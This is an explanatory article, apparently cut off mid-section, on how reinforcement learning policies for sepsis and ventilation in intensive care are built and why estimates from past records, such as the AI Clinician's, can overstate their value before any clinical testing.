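# Human checking of reinforcement learning treatment policies in intensive care before clinical use

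## How a treatment policy is learned from intensive care records

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of machine learning in which a program learns which actions lead to the highest total reward over a sequence of decisions. It suits problems where the result of a choice appears only later and depends on the choices that follow, as in board games or vehicle control. Over the past fifteen years or so, researchers have applied it to intensive care, where doctors adjust drugs, fluids and machines many times a day and the hospital's computers record most of what happens. The result is a policy, which is a rule that specifies the treatment for each patient state. The policy can recommend a dose that appears in no guideline, without explaining why the dose should work, so people checking it before clinical use need to understand how it was learned.

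Sepsis, acute and life-threatening organ dysfunction due to infection, is the most studied case. The international treatment guideline *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Oczkowski, Rochwerg and colleagues, 2026) puts its yearly toll at about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths. In septic shock, its most severe form, the blood vessels widen, blood pressure falls and the organs receive too little blood. Doctors treat it mainly with intravenous fluid, which fills the circulation, and a vasopressor (usually norepinephrine), which raises the pressure by narrowing the vessels. They guide treatment by the mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average blood pressure over a heartbeat.

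How much fluid and vasopressor to give is in dispute. The 2026 review *Sepsis* summarizes current guidance as at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, norepinephrine as the first vasopressor, and an initial MAP target of about 65 mm Hg. There is less evidence to guide treatment after those first hours. Two large trials, CLOVERS and CLASSIC, compared restrictive fluid treatment with a more usual approach and found no significant difference in mortality. The best pressure target is also uncertain. The German guideline, *S3 guideline on sepsis* (2025), describes a trial that compared a MAP of 65–70 mm Hg with one of 80–85. Within 28 days, 34.0% of patients in the lower group and 36.6% in the higher group had died, a difference that chance could explain. Patients in the higher group had more heart rhythm disturbances, but those with long-standing high blood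 pressure needed less kidney replacement therapy. *The Implementation Gap in Early Septic Shock Resuscitation* (2026) notes that the 2026 international guideline suggests 60–65 mm Hg for adults aged 65 and over. That article treats it as settled that starting a vasopressor earlier is generally better, whereas *Sepsis* says that early norepinephrine controls shock better but has not been proven to improve survival.

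So a reviewer often has no agreed right answer to compare an unusual recommendation with. The same uncertainty drew researchers to the records. Doctors treat similar patients differently, and those differences might show which choices are associated with survival.

### States, actions and rewards

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built the best-known policy of this kind, the AI Clinician. They used MIMIC-III, an open database of admissions to the intensive care units of a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. They found 17,083 usable admissions with sepsis and took up to 72 hours of data from each, starting a day before the estimated onset of sepsis. They used four fifths of the admissions to build candidate versions of the policy and the rest to choose between them.

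Offline reinforcement learning (RL) learns a treatment policy only from records of past decisions, with no trial and error on patients. A program learning a board game can try a bad move and lose, but nobody can let a program try bad doses on patients, so it can learn only from the treatments doctors chose.

The first step is to define the state, a summary of the patient at one moment. Komorowski and colleagues divided each record into 4-hour steps, a coarse division that carries its own risks, and described each step by 48 variables: age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory values, and drugs and fluids received. A clustering algorithm, which groups similar rows of numbers, then sorted all the steps into 750 groups, each of which is one state. A patient might be in state 212 at noon and state 480 at four o'clock. Two further states represent death and discharge. After this step, the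 method no longer uses the individual readings and treats patients in the same state as identical. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, object that this loses detail and may hide changes in a patient's condition.

The action is the treatment chosen for each 4-hour step. The researchers divided the total volume of fluid and the highest dose of vasopressor in each step into five levels. Level 1 is no treatment, and the other four each contain a quarter of the nonzero doses that doctors gave.

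| Level | Fluid over 4 hours (mL) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute, as norepinephrine) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The policy chooses among 25 possible actions, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. It does not cover antibiotics, surgery to remove the source of infection, or anything else doctors do for sepsis.

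The reward is the score the program receives for how good the result was. In the AI Clinician, every step scores zero except the last one in the patient's course, which scores +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

With these pieces in place the goal has an exact form. Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$. The return from that step onward is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

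where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for a little less. Komorowski and colleagues set it at 0.99, so that a reward 18 steps away, three full days, still keeps about 83% of its weight. The program looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t]$, which is the average return over all the courses that patients might take under that policy. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward. A state worth +80 is one from which patients mostly survive.

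People choose the reward, and their choice can matter more than the algorithm. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) trained two policies for pain and sedation drugs on the same 47,144 intensive care stays. The first policy's reward covered only pain reduction, while the second's added a penalty for death up to 30 days after discharge. In the records, patients had less pain when doctors' doses were closer to either policy. Doses closer to the pain-only policy were also weakly associated with more deaths (correlation 0.119), while doses closer to the second policy were associated with fewer deaths (−0.316). These correlations in past records cannot prove that either policy would cause or prevent deaths, but they do show that a reviewer should read the reward before reading any results.

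### From counts to a policy

The method also needs an estimate of what each action leads to, which Komorowski and colleagues obtained by counting. Suppose the records contain 40 occasions on which a patient in state 212 received action 7, and on 30 of them the patient's next state was 480. The transition probability from 212 to 480 under action 7 is then 30/40, or 0.75. The model's only information about how patients respond to treatment is a table of these fractions for every state and action.

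Each entry in the table is based on fewer examples than the size of the database suggests. About 13,700 admissions with an average of some 14 steps make roughly 260 visits to each state, which would give about ten examples of each of the 25 actions if doctors had chosen them equally often. Because doctors chose some actions less often than others, the researchers dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which also kept the program from recommending actions doctors hardly ever take.

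Policy iteration turns the table into a policy. It starts with a random policy and works out the value $V^\pi(s)$ of every state under it from the equation

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$, $T$ is the transition table and $R(s')$ is the reward for arriving in the next state $s'$. The value of a state depends on the rewards and slightly discounted values of the states that tend to follow it. The program then switches each state in turn to the action with the highest value, recalculates the values, and repeats until nothing changes.

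An example with invented numbers shows one such switch. In state 212, action 7 leads to a state with a value of 60 three times in four and otherwise to one with a value of −20, so the action's value is 0.99 × (0.75 × 60 − 0.25 × 20), or 39.6. Action 12 leads to the same two states with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, which gives 27.7. The policy for state 212 therefore becomes action 7. The calculation does not account for why some patients in state 212 received action 7 and others action 12.

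Komorowski and colleagues repeated the procedure 500 times with different groupings of the patients, kept the policy with the best cautious estimate of its value, and evaluated it on a second database of 79,073 admissions from 128 American hospitals. Their main claim is that the value of the AI Clinician's choices was "on average reliably higher" than the value of the doctors' choices. On the scale from −100 to +100, the median estimates were 84.5 for the program's policy and 56.9 for the clinicians' policy, meaning the pattern of treatment in the recorded data. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations. On average the program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the second database were on a vasopressor 17% of the time, and would have been on one 30% of the time under the program's policy. All of these figures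 were calculated from old records, and estimates of that kind have serious faults.

The claim drew much criticism, some of it about safety. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), describing the work as a proof of concept and the system as "nowhere near ready as a medical device". They wrote that the first version might well have learned some incorrect decisions, so it needed further development and prospective testing.

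### No physiological rationale

The method just described includes no information about what a vasopressor does. The 25 actions are only labels, and the program has no information that level 3 lies between level 2 and level 4, or that one axis of the grid is a drug and the other is intravenous fluid. If someone renumbered the actions at random, policy iteration would return the same policy under the new numbers. Blood pressure is one of the 48 variables used in the clustering, but the reward does not include it.

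The equation also has no term that makes doses change gradually. The policy looks up the patient's current state and returns the action stored for it. If a patient moves to a neighbouring state and back, and the two states have very different stored actions, the recommendation can go from no vasopressor to the highest level and back to none within eight hours. A nurse or doctor would immediately see that this is odd.

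The policy contains associations from the records, which show how patients in a given state who received a given action tended to move to other states, and whether they then tended to live or die. Some of these associations reflect real physiology, since vasopressors raised blood pressure in the Boston patients as they do elsewhere, but that physiology is mixed with everything else that made doctors choose the drug.

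This comes from the design, not from RL itself. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between patient dynamics learned from data, dynamics that researchers specify from known mechanisms, and hybrids of the two. Several early studies of the sedative propofol, reviewed by Liu, See and colleagues, are of the second type. Their programs learned on patients simulated with equations for how the drug spreads through the body, so the basic pharmacology was built in from the start.

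Komorowski and colleagues left physiology out of the reward because, they argue, treatments in some trials improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels without improving survival, or even made survival worse. A policy rewarded for a good MAP might only repeat the habit, common among junior doctors, of making the numbers look right. This is a fair argument for making survival the goal, but it leaves the reviewer without a chain of reasons to follow, and the substitutes are weak. The 2018 paper ranked the variables that best predicted when the program would recommend a drug and found the ranking clinically sensible, but in 2019 Komorowski and colleagues agreed that this does not explain a recommendation for an individual patient.

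Restricting the program to common actions gives limited protection. The same reply reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the clinicians had taken the recommended action. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, 5% or fewer had taken it. Some of those recommendations may be good, but they are the ones for which the records hold the fewest examples to judge by.

### Sicker patients, more treatment

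A numerical example shows the problem with relying on association. In a hypothetical group of 200 patients with sepsis, half are much sicker than the other half, and a drug helps everyone a little. Doctors sensibly give the higher dose mostly to the sicker patients.

| | Died on lower dose | Died on higher dose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 less sick patients | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| 100 sicker patients | 10 of 20 (50%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
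| All 200 | 18 of 100 (18%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

The higher dose is better in each group, but it looks almost twice as deadly in the bottom row because the patients who received it were already more severely ill. Severity is a confounder here because it influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

A program that learns from these records will choose the higher dose for both groups if the recorded variables separate them into two states. If the database lacks the information the doctors used to tell who was sicker, all 200 patients will fall into one state and the program will choose the lower dose for everybody. At the death rates in the table, that policy would lead to 60 deaths, compared with the 51 that occurred under the doctors, yet the program would calculate that its policy was an improvement. Having a thousand times as many patients would not help, because the percentages would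 stay the same.

The AI Clinician's 48 variables include many signs of severity, so it is much less prone to confounding than the program in the example. Komorowski and colleagues also removed one strong source of confounding by excluding patients whose doctors stopped the vasopressor after judging the case hopeless. Such patients soon die, so a program that learned from their records would associate stopping the drug with death and might draw the wrong lessons. The AI Clinician's policy recommends more vasopressor than the doctors gave, so the crude pattern in the table, where more drug looks like more death, cannot be the only influence on it.

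Nobody can show from the records alone that they include every confounder. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) notes that RL models assume they do, and calls this assumption "rarely true". Its example is the overall impression that a clinician forms at the bedside and never enters in the record. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, likewise considers the core problem of the acute-care studies to be that the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons the record captures only in part.

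A real example comes from the dispute over the AI Clinician. Jeter and colleagues, who had criticised the system, published the course of one patient whose MAP stayed around 50 mm Hg for more than ten hours while the doctors hardly raised the vasopressor. This looks like poor care. Komorowski and colleagues replied that external factors most probably explained it and that the patient perhaps did not belong in the training data. They may well be right, but a program has no way to infer this, and a database of this size will hold other such patients whose records nobody has examined.

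### What "unvalidated" means

Machine learning researchers and doctors use the word "validation" differently, which causes confusion. Komorowski and colleagues call their second set of hospitals a validation cohort, in the usual machine learning sense that its data were not used to build the policy. But doctors chose every dose in those hospitals too. A policy that has never chosen a treatment for a patient is unvalidated in the clinical sense, however many records researchers have tested it on.

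The systematic review *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?* (2023) covered 36 articles and conference papers published up to March 2022. In every one, the program outperformed the doctors in a comparison based on retrospective data. The review rated the risk of bias as high throughout and found no study that had demonstrated better outcomes for patients. Since such different methods all succeeded, the results probably reflect how the policies were evaluated more than how good they were. Newer work has not changed the picture much, and Zhao still finds many policies but little evidence from actual interventions. Trials of other computer aids in intensive care suggest how hard it is to improve patient outcomes. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) found ten randomised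 trials with about 100,000 patients. Eight showed improvements in some part of the process of care. Two showed lower mortality, and both tested systems that predict or warn but leave the choice of treatment to the doctor.

Besides treating sepsis, researchers have trained policies to adjust ventilators, to decide when a patient can breathe without one, to dose sedatives and painkillers, and to dose the blood thinner heparin so as to balance the risks of clotting and bleeding. For insulin, Frost and Harris (2026) published *Insulin4RL*, a dataset of more than 375,000 dosing decisions in 12,209 patients. They note that because prospective trials are so scarce, estimates from past records have become the standard way to judge safety and benefit. All these policies are learned from records of past intensive care, so the same questions about reward, thin data and confounding apply to each.

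People can check such a policy at several points before it influences care. They can first examine whether the states leave out something a doctor would want to know, whether the actions are real clinical choices, and what the reward encourages. They can also ask whether the records hold enough examples of the recommended treatments and what might have confounded the data. Statisticians can estimate the policy's value from past records, clinicians can review its recommendations case by case, and engineers can test it against written safety limits or on simulated patients. Experiments can show what doctors do when the advice on the screen is wrong. The system can then run on live patient data with its output hidden from those giving care, before a supervised trial in patients. Zhao arranges such checks as rungs of a ladder, where the higher rungs depend on the lower ones but don't replace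 them. For example, a trial would not make up for a badly chosen reward, but choosing the reward well does not show that patients get better.

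## Estimates of a policy's value from past records

Off-policy evaluation uses records of care under one policy to estimate how patients would fare under a new one. Most papers in the field offer such an estimate as their main evidence. VentAI, a policy for ventilator settings, is a typical case. Its estimated return in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (2021) was 83.3 in one database and 84.1 in another, compared with 51.1 for physicians' usual care. Physicians chose the settings in both databases, so both VentAI figures are estimates of what would have happened if they had followed the policy instead.

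Such a calculation can be badly wrong and still produce a precise number. A clinician reviewing a policy needs a little algebra to understand which patients the number comes from, but does not have to redo the calculation.

### Importance sampling

Most methods build on importance sampling. The idea is to look in the records for patients whose treatment happened to follow the new policy, and to see how they did. For $N$ patients the estimate is

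$$\hat V^{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

where $G_i$ is the return of patient $i$ and $T_i$ is the number of steps in that patient's stay. The weight $w_i$ is a product of ratios, one for each step. The top of each ratio is the probability that the new policy $\pi$ would choose the treatment the patient actually received. The bottom is the same probability under the clinicians' policy $\mu$, which researchers have to estimate from the records too.

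Many learned policies name exactly one action for each state. The top of the ratio is then 1 if the doctor took that action and 0 if not. Because a single zero makes the whole product zero, a patient counts only if the doctors followed the policy's recommendation at every step. Each patient who counts also represents similar patients whose doctors chose differently. If the doctors had probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25 of choosing the recommended action at the three steps of a short stay, the patient's weight is 1/(0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25), or 20.

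With enough patients, the average is accurate as long as the recorded states include every confounder and doctors took each recommended action at least some of the time. The difficulty is having enough patients. The table gives the chance that a whole stay matches a fixed policy, assuming that doctors agree with the policy equally often at every step. The last column applies this chance to 19,275 patients, the size of one widely used sepsis dataset, assuming each stayed for the dataset's average of 13 four-hour steps.

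| Agreement at each step | 4-step stay matches | 13-step stay matches | Patients who count, of 19,275 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.012% (1 in 8,192) | about 2 |
| 80% | 41% | 5.5% | about 1,060 |
| 90% | 66% | 25% | about 4,900 |

A policy that differs from doctors half the time might teach them something, but almost no patients in the records were treated as it recommends throughout their stay. Short stays match the policy far more often than long ones, so the estimate depends mostly on patients who left intensive care or died quickly. These patients may have little in common with those for whom anyone would want advice.

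The effective sample size measures how many patients an estimate really depends on. A common formula is

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals $N$ if all $N$ patients have equal weight. It is close to 1 if one patient has nearly all the weight, however large the database. Some researchers instead count the patients whose weight is above zero, which gives an equal or higher figure.

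### Weighted, doubly robust and model-based versions

Statisticians have several ways to limit the effect of large weights. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$, so the estimate is an average of returns that real patients had and can't fall outside the possible range. However, it is biased in small samples. If only one patient's treatment matched the policy, the estimate is that patient's outcome. Per-decision versions multiply each reward only by the ratios up to that point in the stay, but this helps little when the only reward comes at the end.

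A model-based estimate needs no matching because researchers calculate the policy's value inside a model of how patients respond to treatment, such as the AI Clinician's table of transitions. Any error in the model directly affects the estimate. Komorowski and colleagues checked their model by generating 2.5 million artificial patient courses under the clinicians' policy, and 22.47% of these patients died, compared with 22.5% in the data. The model therefore fits mortality well under the way doctors already treat patients, but its predictions for other treatments could still be wrong. Fitted Q evaluation, now popular, trains a model to predict the return of each action if the new policy is followed afterwards. It has to extrapolate for actions doctors seldom took.

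Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches by using the weighted records to correct a model's prediction. In large samples, the result is right if either the model or the estimate of the clinicians' policy is right. When only a handful of patients were treated as the policy recommends, the correction is mostly noise, which adds to the model's error.

None of these refinements helps with a confounder missing from the states, or with timing errors in the records that cause a state to include the effect of a treatment recorded as given later.

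### Four policies on the same records

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested these methods on sepsis in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Several of the AI Clinician's developers, including Komorowski and Celi, took part. The team used the 19,275 MIMIC-III patients in the table above, with 750 states and the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. They split the patients at random 50 times. Each time, they learned a policy from 80% of the patients and estimated its value on the other 20% with four estimators: per-decision importance sampling, the doubly robust method, and a weighted version of each. They added a model-based estimate for comparison.

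The unweighted estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. The formula produces such values when data are sparse. If doctors took the recommended action at all 13 steps of a patient's stay, and the probability of their doing so was 0.2 at each step, that one patient has a weight of 5¹³, or about 1.2 billion. The weighted estimators gave believable values, but Gottesman and colleagues warn that the unweighted results should lower confidence in these too, since both depend on the same few patients.

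They then compared the learned policy with three others: the clinicians' policy, one that picks actions at random, and one that never gives fluid or vasopressor. The ranking depended on the estimator. By the weighted doubly robust estimate, the learned policy looked best, and it was the only one with a fairly narrow spread of estimates lying mostly above the clinicians' value. However, the medians of all four policies were close together, and this estimator retains some of its model's upward bias. With the weighted per-decision estimator, which uses no model, the learned policy's advantage disappeared and the policy of never giving either treatment came out best.

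Nobody believes that withholding fluid and vasopressors from every patient with sepsis is the best treatment. The only patients whose records match that policy are those who received neither, and doctors withhold both when a patient is not very ill. The estimator used the records of these low-risk patients and counted their survival as an effect of the policy.

Of the 3,855 patients in a test set, an average of 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that takes the doctors' most common action in each state matched only 167 patients, with stays averaging 6 steps. So a low effective sample size means that the records provide little evidence about a policy, but it isn't in itself a sign that the policy is reckless.

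One remedy Gottesman and colleagues suggest is to evaluate policies that spread their probability over several reasonable actions, so that more patients' records count toward the estimate. A doctor would then choose from a short list of options. A reviewer should check that the policy shown on the screen is the one the researchers evaluated, because the estimate does not apply if the screen displays only the top option.

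The policy itself may also depend on chance. When the same researchers grouped patients into 100 states and repeated the grouping from different random starting points, the new policies chose the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. A value estimate for one of these policies is therefore weak evidence about the next policy the same program would produce.

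### The ceiling check

In a footnote, Gottesman and colleagues work out what their numbers would mean in deaths. It needs no statistics and any reviewer can do it. When the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, and nothing in between, the value of a policy is roughly

$$V \approx 100\,\gamma^{T}\,(1-2m)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $T$ the average number of steps in a stay and $m$ the proportion of patients who die. In their data $\gamma$ was 0.95 and $T$ was 13, so $\gamma^T$ is about 0.51. With the actual mortality of 21%, the formula gives 30 for the clinicians' policy, which agreed with the estimate. If nobody died, it would give about 50. The model-based estimate for the learned policy was 70. To earn that, the policy would have to save every patient and also get them out of intensive care in about half the usual time.

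To run the check on another paper, a reviewer needs the reward, the discount factor, the average number of steps and the death rate in the records. With the actual death rate, the formula should give a value close to the one reported for the clinicians' policy. If it doesn't, there is a problem even before the reviewer considers the new policy. Setting the death rate $m$ to zero gives the maximum value for stays of average length. When stays vary a lot, the true maximum is a little higher, and averaging $\gamma^T$ over the individual stays gives it exactly. The reviewer can also solve for $m$ to convert the new policy's claimed value into a death rate, then judge whether that rate is plausible.

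The AI Clinician passes this check, but its published value implies a death rate that seems too low. Its discount factor was 0.99, and Komorowski and colleagues give the average stay in their Boston data as 14.4 steps, so the highest possible value is about 87. If stays in the second database were similar, the published value of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of 1–2%, and the 56.9 for the clinicians' policy to about 17%. Even without discounting, 84.5 would mean that fewer than 8% died. For comparison, death rates in the trial of two blood pressure targets differed by only 2.6 percentage points. Different doses of fluid and vasopressor seem very unlikely to save most of the patients who now die of sepsis. More likely, much of the weight in the estimate fell on patients who would have survived anyway.

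### The dispute over the zero-drug policy

The 2018 AI Clinician paper estimated the value of a "zero-drug" policy, which gives no fluid or vasopressor to any patient. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 candidate models. They argued that something must be wrong with the model or with how its makers had evaluated it.

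Some patients die despite the best possible care, and their deaths count in full against the clinicians' policy. If a learned policy would have treated those patients differently, they get almost no weight in the estimate of its value, so their deaths barely affect its score. A policy could therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors in the hardest cases, because the records don't show how those patients would have fared under its treatment.

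Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the method with hourly data from 5,366 patients who had received both fluid and a vasopressor. About 40% of them had died. The best policy had an estimated value of 40, which they convert to roughly 30% mortality. Yet for the patient mentioned earlier, whose MAP stayed low for hours, it recommended no treatment during much of that time. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model trained on a fraction of the data, and that nobody can judge a policy from one patient. Both objections are fair, but the example still shows that a policy with a high estimated value can make a very strange recommendation.

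Komorowski and colleagues agree that the estimate for the zero-drug policy covers only the healthiest patients, because it discards everyone who received any drug. They deny that the same thing happened to the AI Clinician's estimate, for three reasons. First, the AI Clinician's actions are very different from zero-drug, and it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. Second, the clinicians' policy is closer to zero-drug than the AI Clinician's is, but it has the lowest estimated value of the three. Third, if there were a strong bias towards untreated patients, the AI Clinician would mostly recommend no treatment, which it does not.

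The first reason is true, and it rules out the simplest version of the criticism, that the AI Clinician scores well by giving no drugs. But a policy that differs from the zero-drug policy can still match another unusual group of patients.

The second reason is weaker than it looks. Estimating the value of the clinicians' policy needs no reweighting because every patient in the records was treated under it, so the estimate includes all the hard cases. The clinicians' policy had the lowest estimate, but that would also happen if selection had inflated the other two.

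The third confuses learning with evaluation. Policy iteration works from the table of transitions and doesn't use the weights, which came in only when the researchers chose among the 500 candidates and estimated the winner's value. A bias in the weights could inflate the score without making the policy recommend less treatment. (Jeter and colleagues blur the same line when they suggest that the program learned to avoid difficult patients because of the weighting.)

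The critics showed that this kind of estimate can rank an obviously bad policy above doctors, so a score above doctors is not enough evidence that a policy is good. They did not show that the AI Clinician is a bad policy. The reply showed that the AI Clinician is not equivalent to a policy of giving no drugs, but not that its estimate came from a fair sample of patients. Checking the sample would require knowing how many patients accounted for most of the weight in the estimate, how sick they were and how long they stayed. The 25 short-stay patients in the 2018 experiment, which used a similar policy and the same database, make patient selection the more likely explanation for the high score.

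In the same reply, Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that "little inference can be drawn" where the program and the doctors differ, whichever was right. For a safety reviewer, this is the most important point in the exchange, because recommendations that depart from what doctors do most need checking. Komorowski and colleagues also say that weighted importance sampling and its confidence intervals may be biased.

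### Newer estimates

Methods have improved since 2019, but the shortage of matching patients remains. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that combines a language model that imitates doctors with a second model that picks the most promising of eight suggested doses. On 500 MIMIC-III patients held out of training, the doubly robust estimate of the policy's value was 0.881, compared with 0.667 for doctors, on a scale from −1 to +1. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.091 to 0.300.

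The appendix gives the effective sample size as 1.9 out of 500. A single patient had two thirds of the total weight. The researchers had also capped 47% of the probability ratios to limit extreme values. The interval came from resampling the patients without retraining the models, so it leaves out the uncertainty that retraining would add. Some of the other estimates are impossible, including −1.498 for random treatment and values above +1 for two variants of the method.

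With stays averaging about 9.6 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a value of 0.881 implies that about 2% of patients would die, compared with the 15.2% of test patients who did. The researchers' other estimate, from fitted Q evaluation, was 0.685, which implies about 13%. Both estimates place the policy above doctors, but they imply very different reductions in deaths. The two estimators also share part of their method, yet the paper treats their agreement as a reason for confidence.

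Pei and colleagues disclose nearly all of this and say that their values are not changes in mortality. They report that even a model trained only to imitate doctors had an effective sample size of 2.5, because small differences multiply over a stay. They also cite a 2024 study whose weighted estimate rested on the equivalent of 3.3 patients out of 2,531 admissions. In a second cohort, 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, they kept each policy close enough to the doctors' habits for the weights to stay spread across a reasonable number of patients. The advantage over doctors shrank to 0.058, with an interval that included zero, so the better-supported estimate showed no clear advantage. The constraint may not explain the whole drop, because the patients were different and the policy chose only vasopressor levels.

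An estimate also depends on the reward used to calculate it. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) trained policies for two ventilator settings on data from 1,118 covid-19 admissions in the Netherlands. Their reward combined short-term measures of gas exchange with long-term outcomes such as death and length of stay. Because nobody knows the right balance between the two, they trained policies under six balances and also evaluated each policy under the other five. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 looked good at first, but 44% of those did poorly when the balance changed. With this many candidates, some will also get a high estimate by luck, so a reviewer should ask how many policies the researchers tried before choosing one.

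*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) gives no independent estimate of its sepsis policy's value. It evaluates the policy partly by comparing the values of the policy's actions and the clinicians' actions, both calculated with the model used to train the policy. Training pushes the policy towards actions to which this model assigns high values, so a good score mainly shows that the training worked. The paper also reports 86.4% agreement with clinicians in the last steps of each stay. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it can't show that the remaining recommendations are better than what doctors did, or even safe.

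### Outcomes when doctors happened to agree

Many papers add a simpler check of whether patients did better when their treatment was close to the policy's recommendation. Researchers plot mortality against the difference between the dose given and the dose recommended. If mortality is lowest at zero difference, the curve is U-shaped and the policy appears to be right. The AI Clinician's developers reported this pattern.

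Gottesman and colleagues drew the same curves for a random policy and a policy of never treating, and both were U-shaped. For vasopressors, these curves were indistinguishable from the learned policy's. This is partly because sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and partly because doses were divided into quarters. Most doses are small, so every level except the highest lies close to zero on the graph. Unless a policy recommends the highest level, its curve is nearly a plot of mortality against the dose given.

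VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings and takes intensive care doctors' preferences into account, is the newest example of evidence from agreement, though with a more careful comparison. Lee and colleagues published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026, and developed it using 3,002 of the 4,296 adults in their study. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had more ventilator-free days, a measure that combines survival with time off the machine. The difference was 5.0 days among 283 patients in Seoul and 3.1 days among 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic.

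These differences are better evidence than a raw U-shaped curve because the comparison was weighted to adjust for measured differences between patients, and because they appeared in two hospitals on two continents. They are still associations, since nobody assigned patients to care guided by VentPilot. Nonalgorithmic, a publication by a researcher who works on such methods, points out that doctors may agree with an algorithm more often when a patient is easy to manage. A patient who is recovering steadily needs and gets standard settings, then comes off the ventilator early. When a patient has an unusual problem that the database barely captures, the doctor will choose unusual settings, and the patient will stay on the ventilator longer whatever the settings are.

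The study also used fitted Q evaluation, which estimated a higher reward for VentPilot than for the doctors. This result is in units of reward and is not the source of the 5.0 days. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* (2023), which covers patients waking from general anaesthesia, also reports both a higher estimated reward for its model and worse outcomes the further care departed from the model's advice. The two findings don't confirm each other as independent tests would, because a confounder missing from the records can distort both in the same direction.

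When a study compares patients whose treatment matched the policy with patients whose treatment did not, a reviewer can ask for the same comparison using a deliberately bad policy, such as random settings or no treatment. This takes little extra work. If patients whose treatment happened to match the bad policy also did better, the comparison measures how sick the patients were rather than how good the policy is.

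### Average value and individual harm

Even an exactly correct value estimate is still an average. Suppose a policy prevents 30 deaths among 1,000 patients but causes 10 others through bad recommendations. Its value, ignoring discounting, is 4 points higher than the doctors', but that figure doesn't identify the 10 patients or show what they had in common. A doctor who could recognise and refuse the bad recommendations would want to prevent the 30 deaths without causing the other 10.

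Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. In the records, nearly all such patients received aggressive treatment and many of them died, so every treatment with enough data looked bad, and the program selected treatment that doctors had rarely or never tried. These recommendations could hardly lower the value estimated by importance sampling, because almost no patient in the records had received the recommended care. Another of their policies, which could only decide when to put a patient on a ventilator, did so noticeably more often than doctors. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the excess disappeared. They found both faults by examining what the policies recommended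 and for which patients.

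## Clinicians' review of individual decisions

Gottesman and colleagues noticed two faults in their policies that look equally illogical at the bedside but needed different repairs. The policies recommended intubation (placing a breathing tube so that a ventilator can take over) too often, and a longer list of actions fixed this. They also recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients because of missing records, which a longer list can't supply. For that problem, Gottesman and colleagues advise restricting a policy to treatments that doctors have given often enough for someone to evaluate.

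An average value would not have distinguished these two faults, but a doctor who reads the recommendations alongside real cases often can. Besides the finished policy, Gottesman and colleagues want clinicians to check whether each state describes a recognisable group of patients, whether the reward matches what matters to patients, and whether changing an input changes the recommendation in the expected way.

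### Trajectory inspection

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) turned this kind of review into a four-step procedure in *Trajectory Inspection*. Before applying it, they rebuilt the AI Clinician from its released code, using 20,090 admissions from MIMIC-III and the same 750 states and 25 actions as the original.

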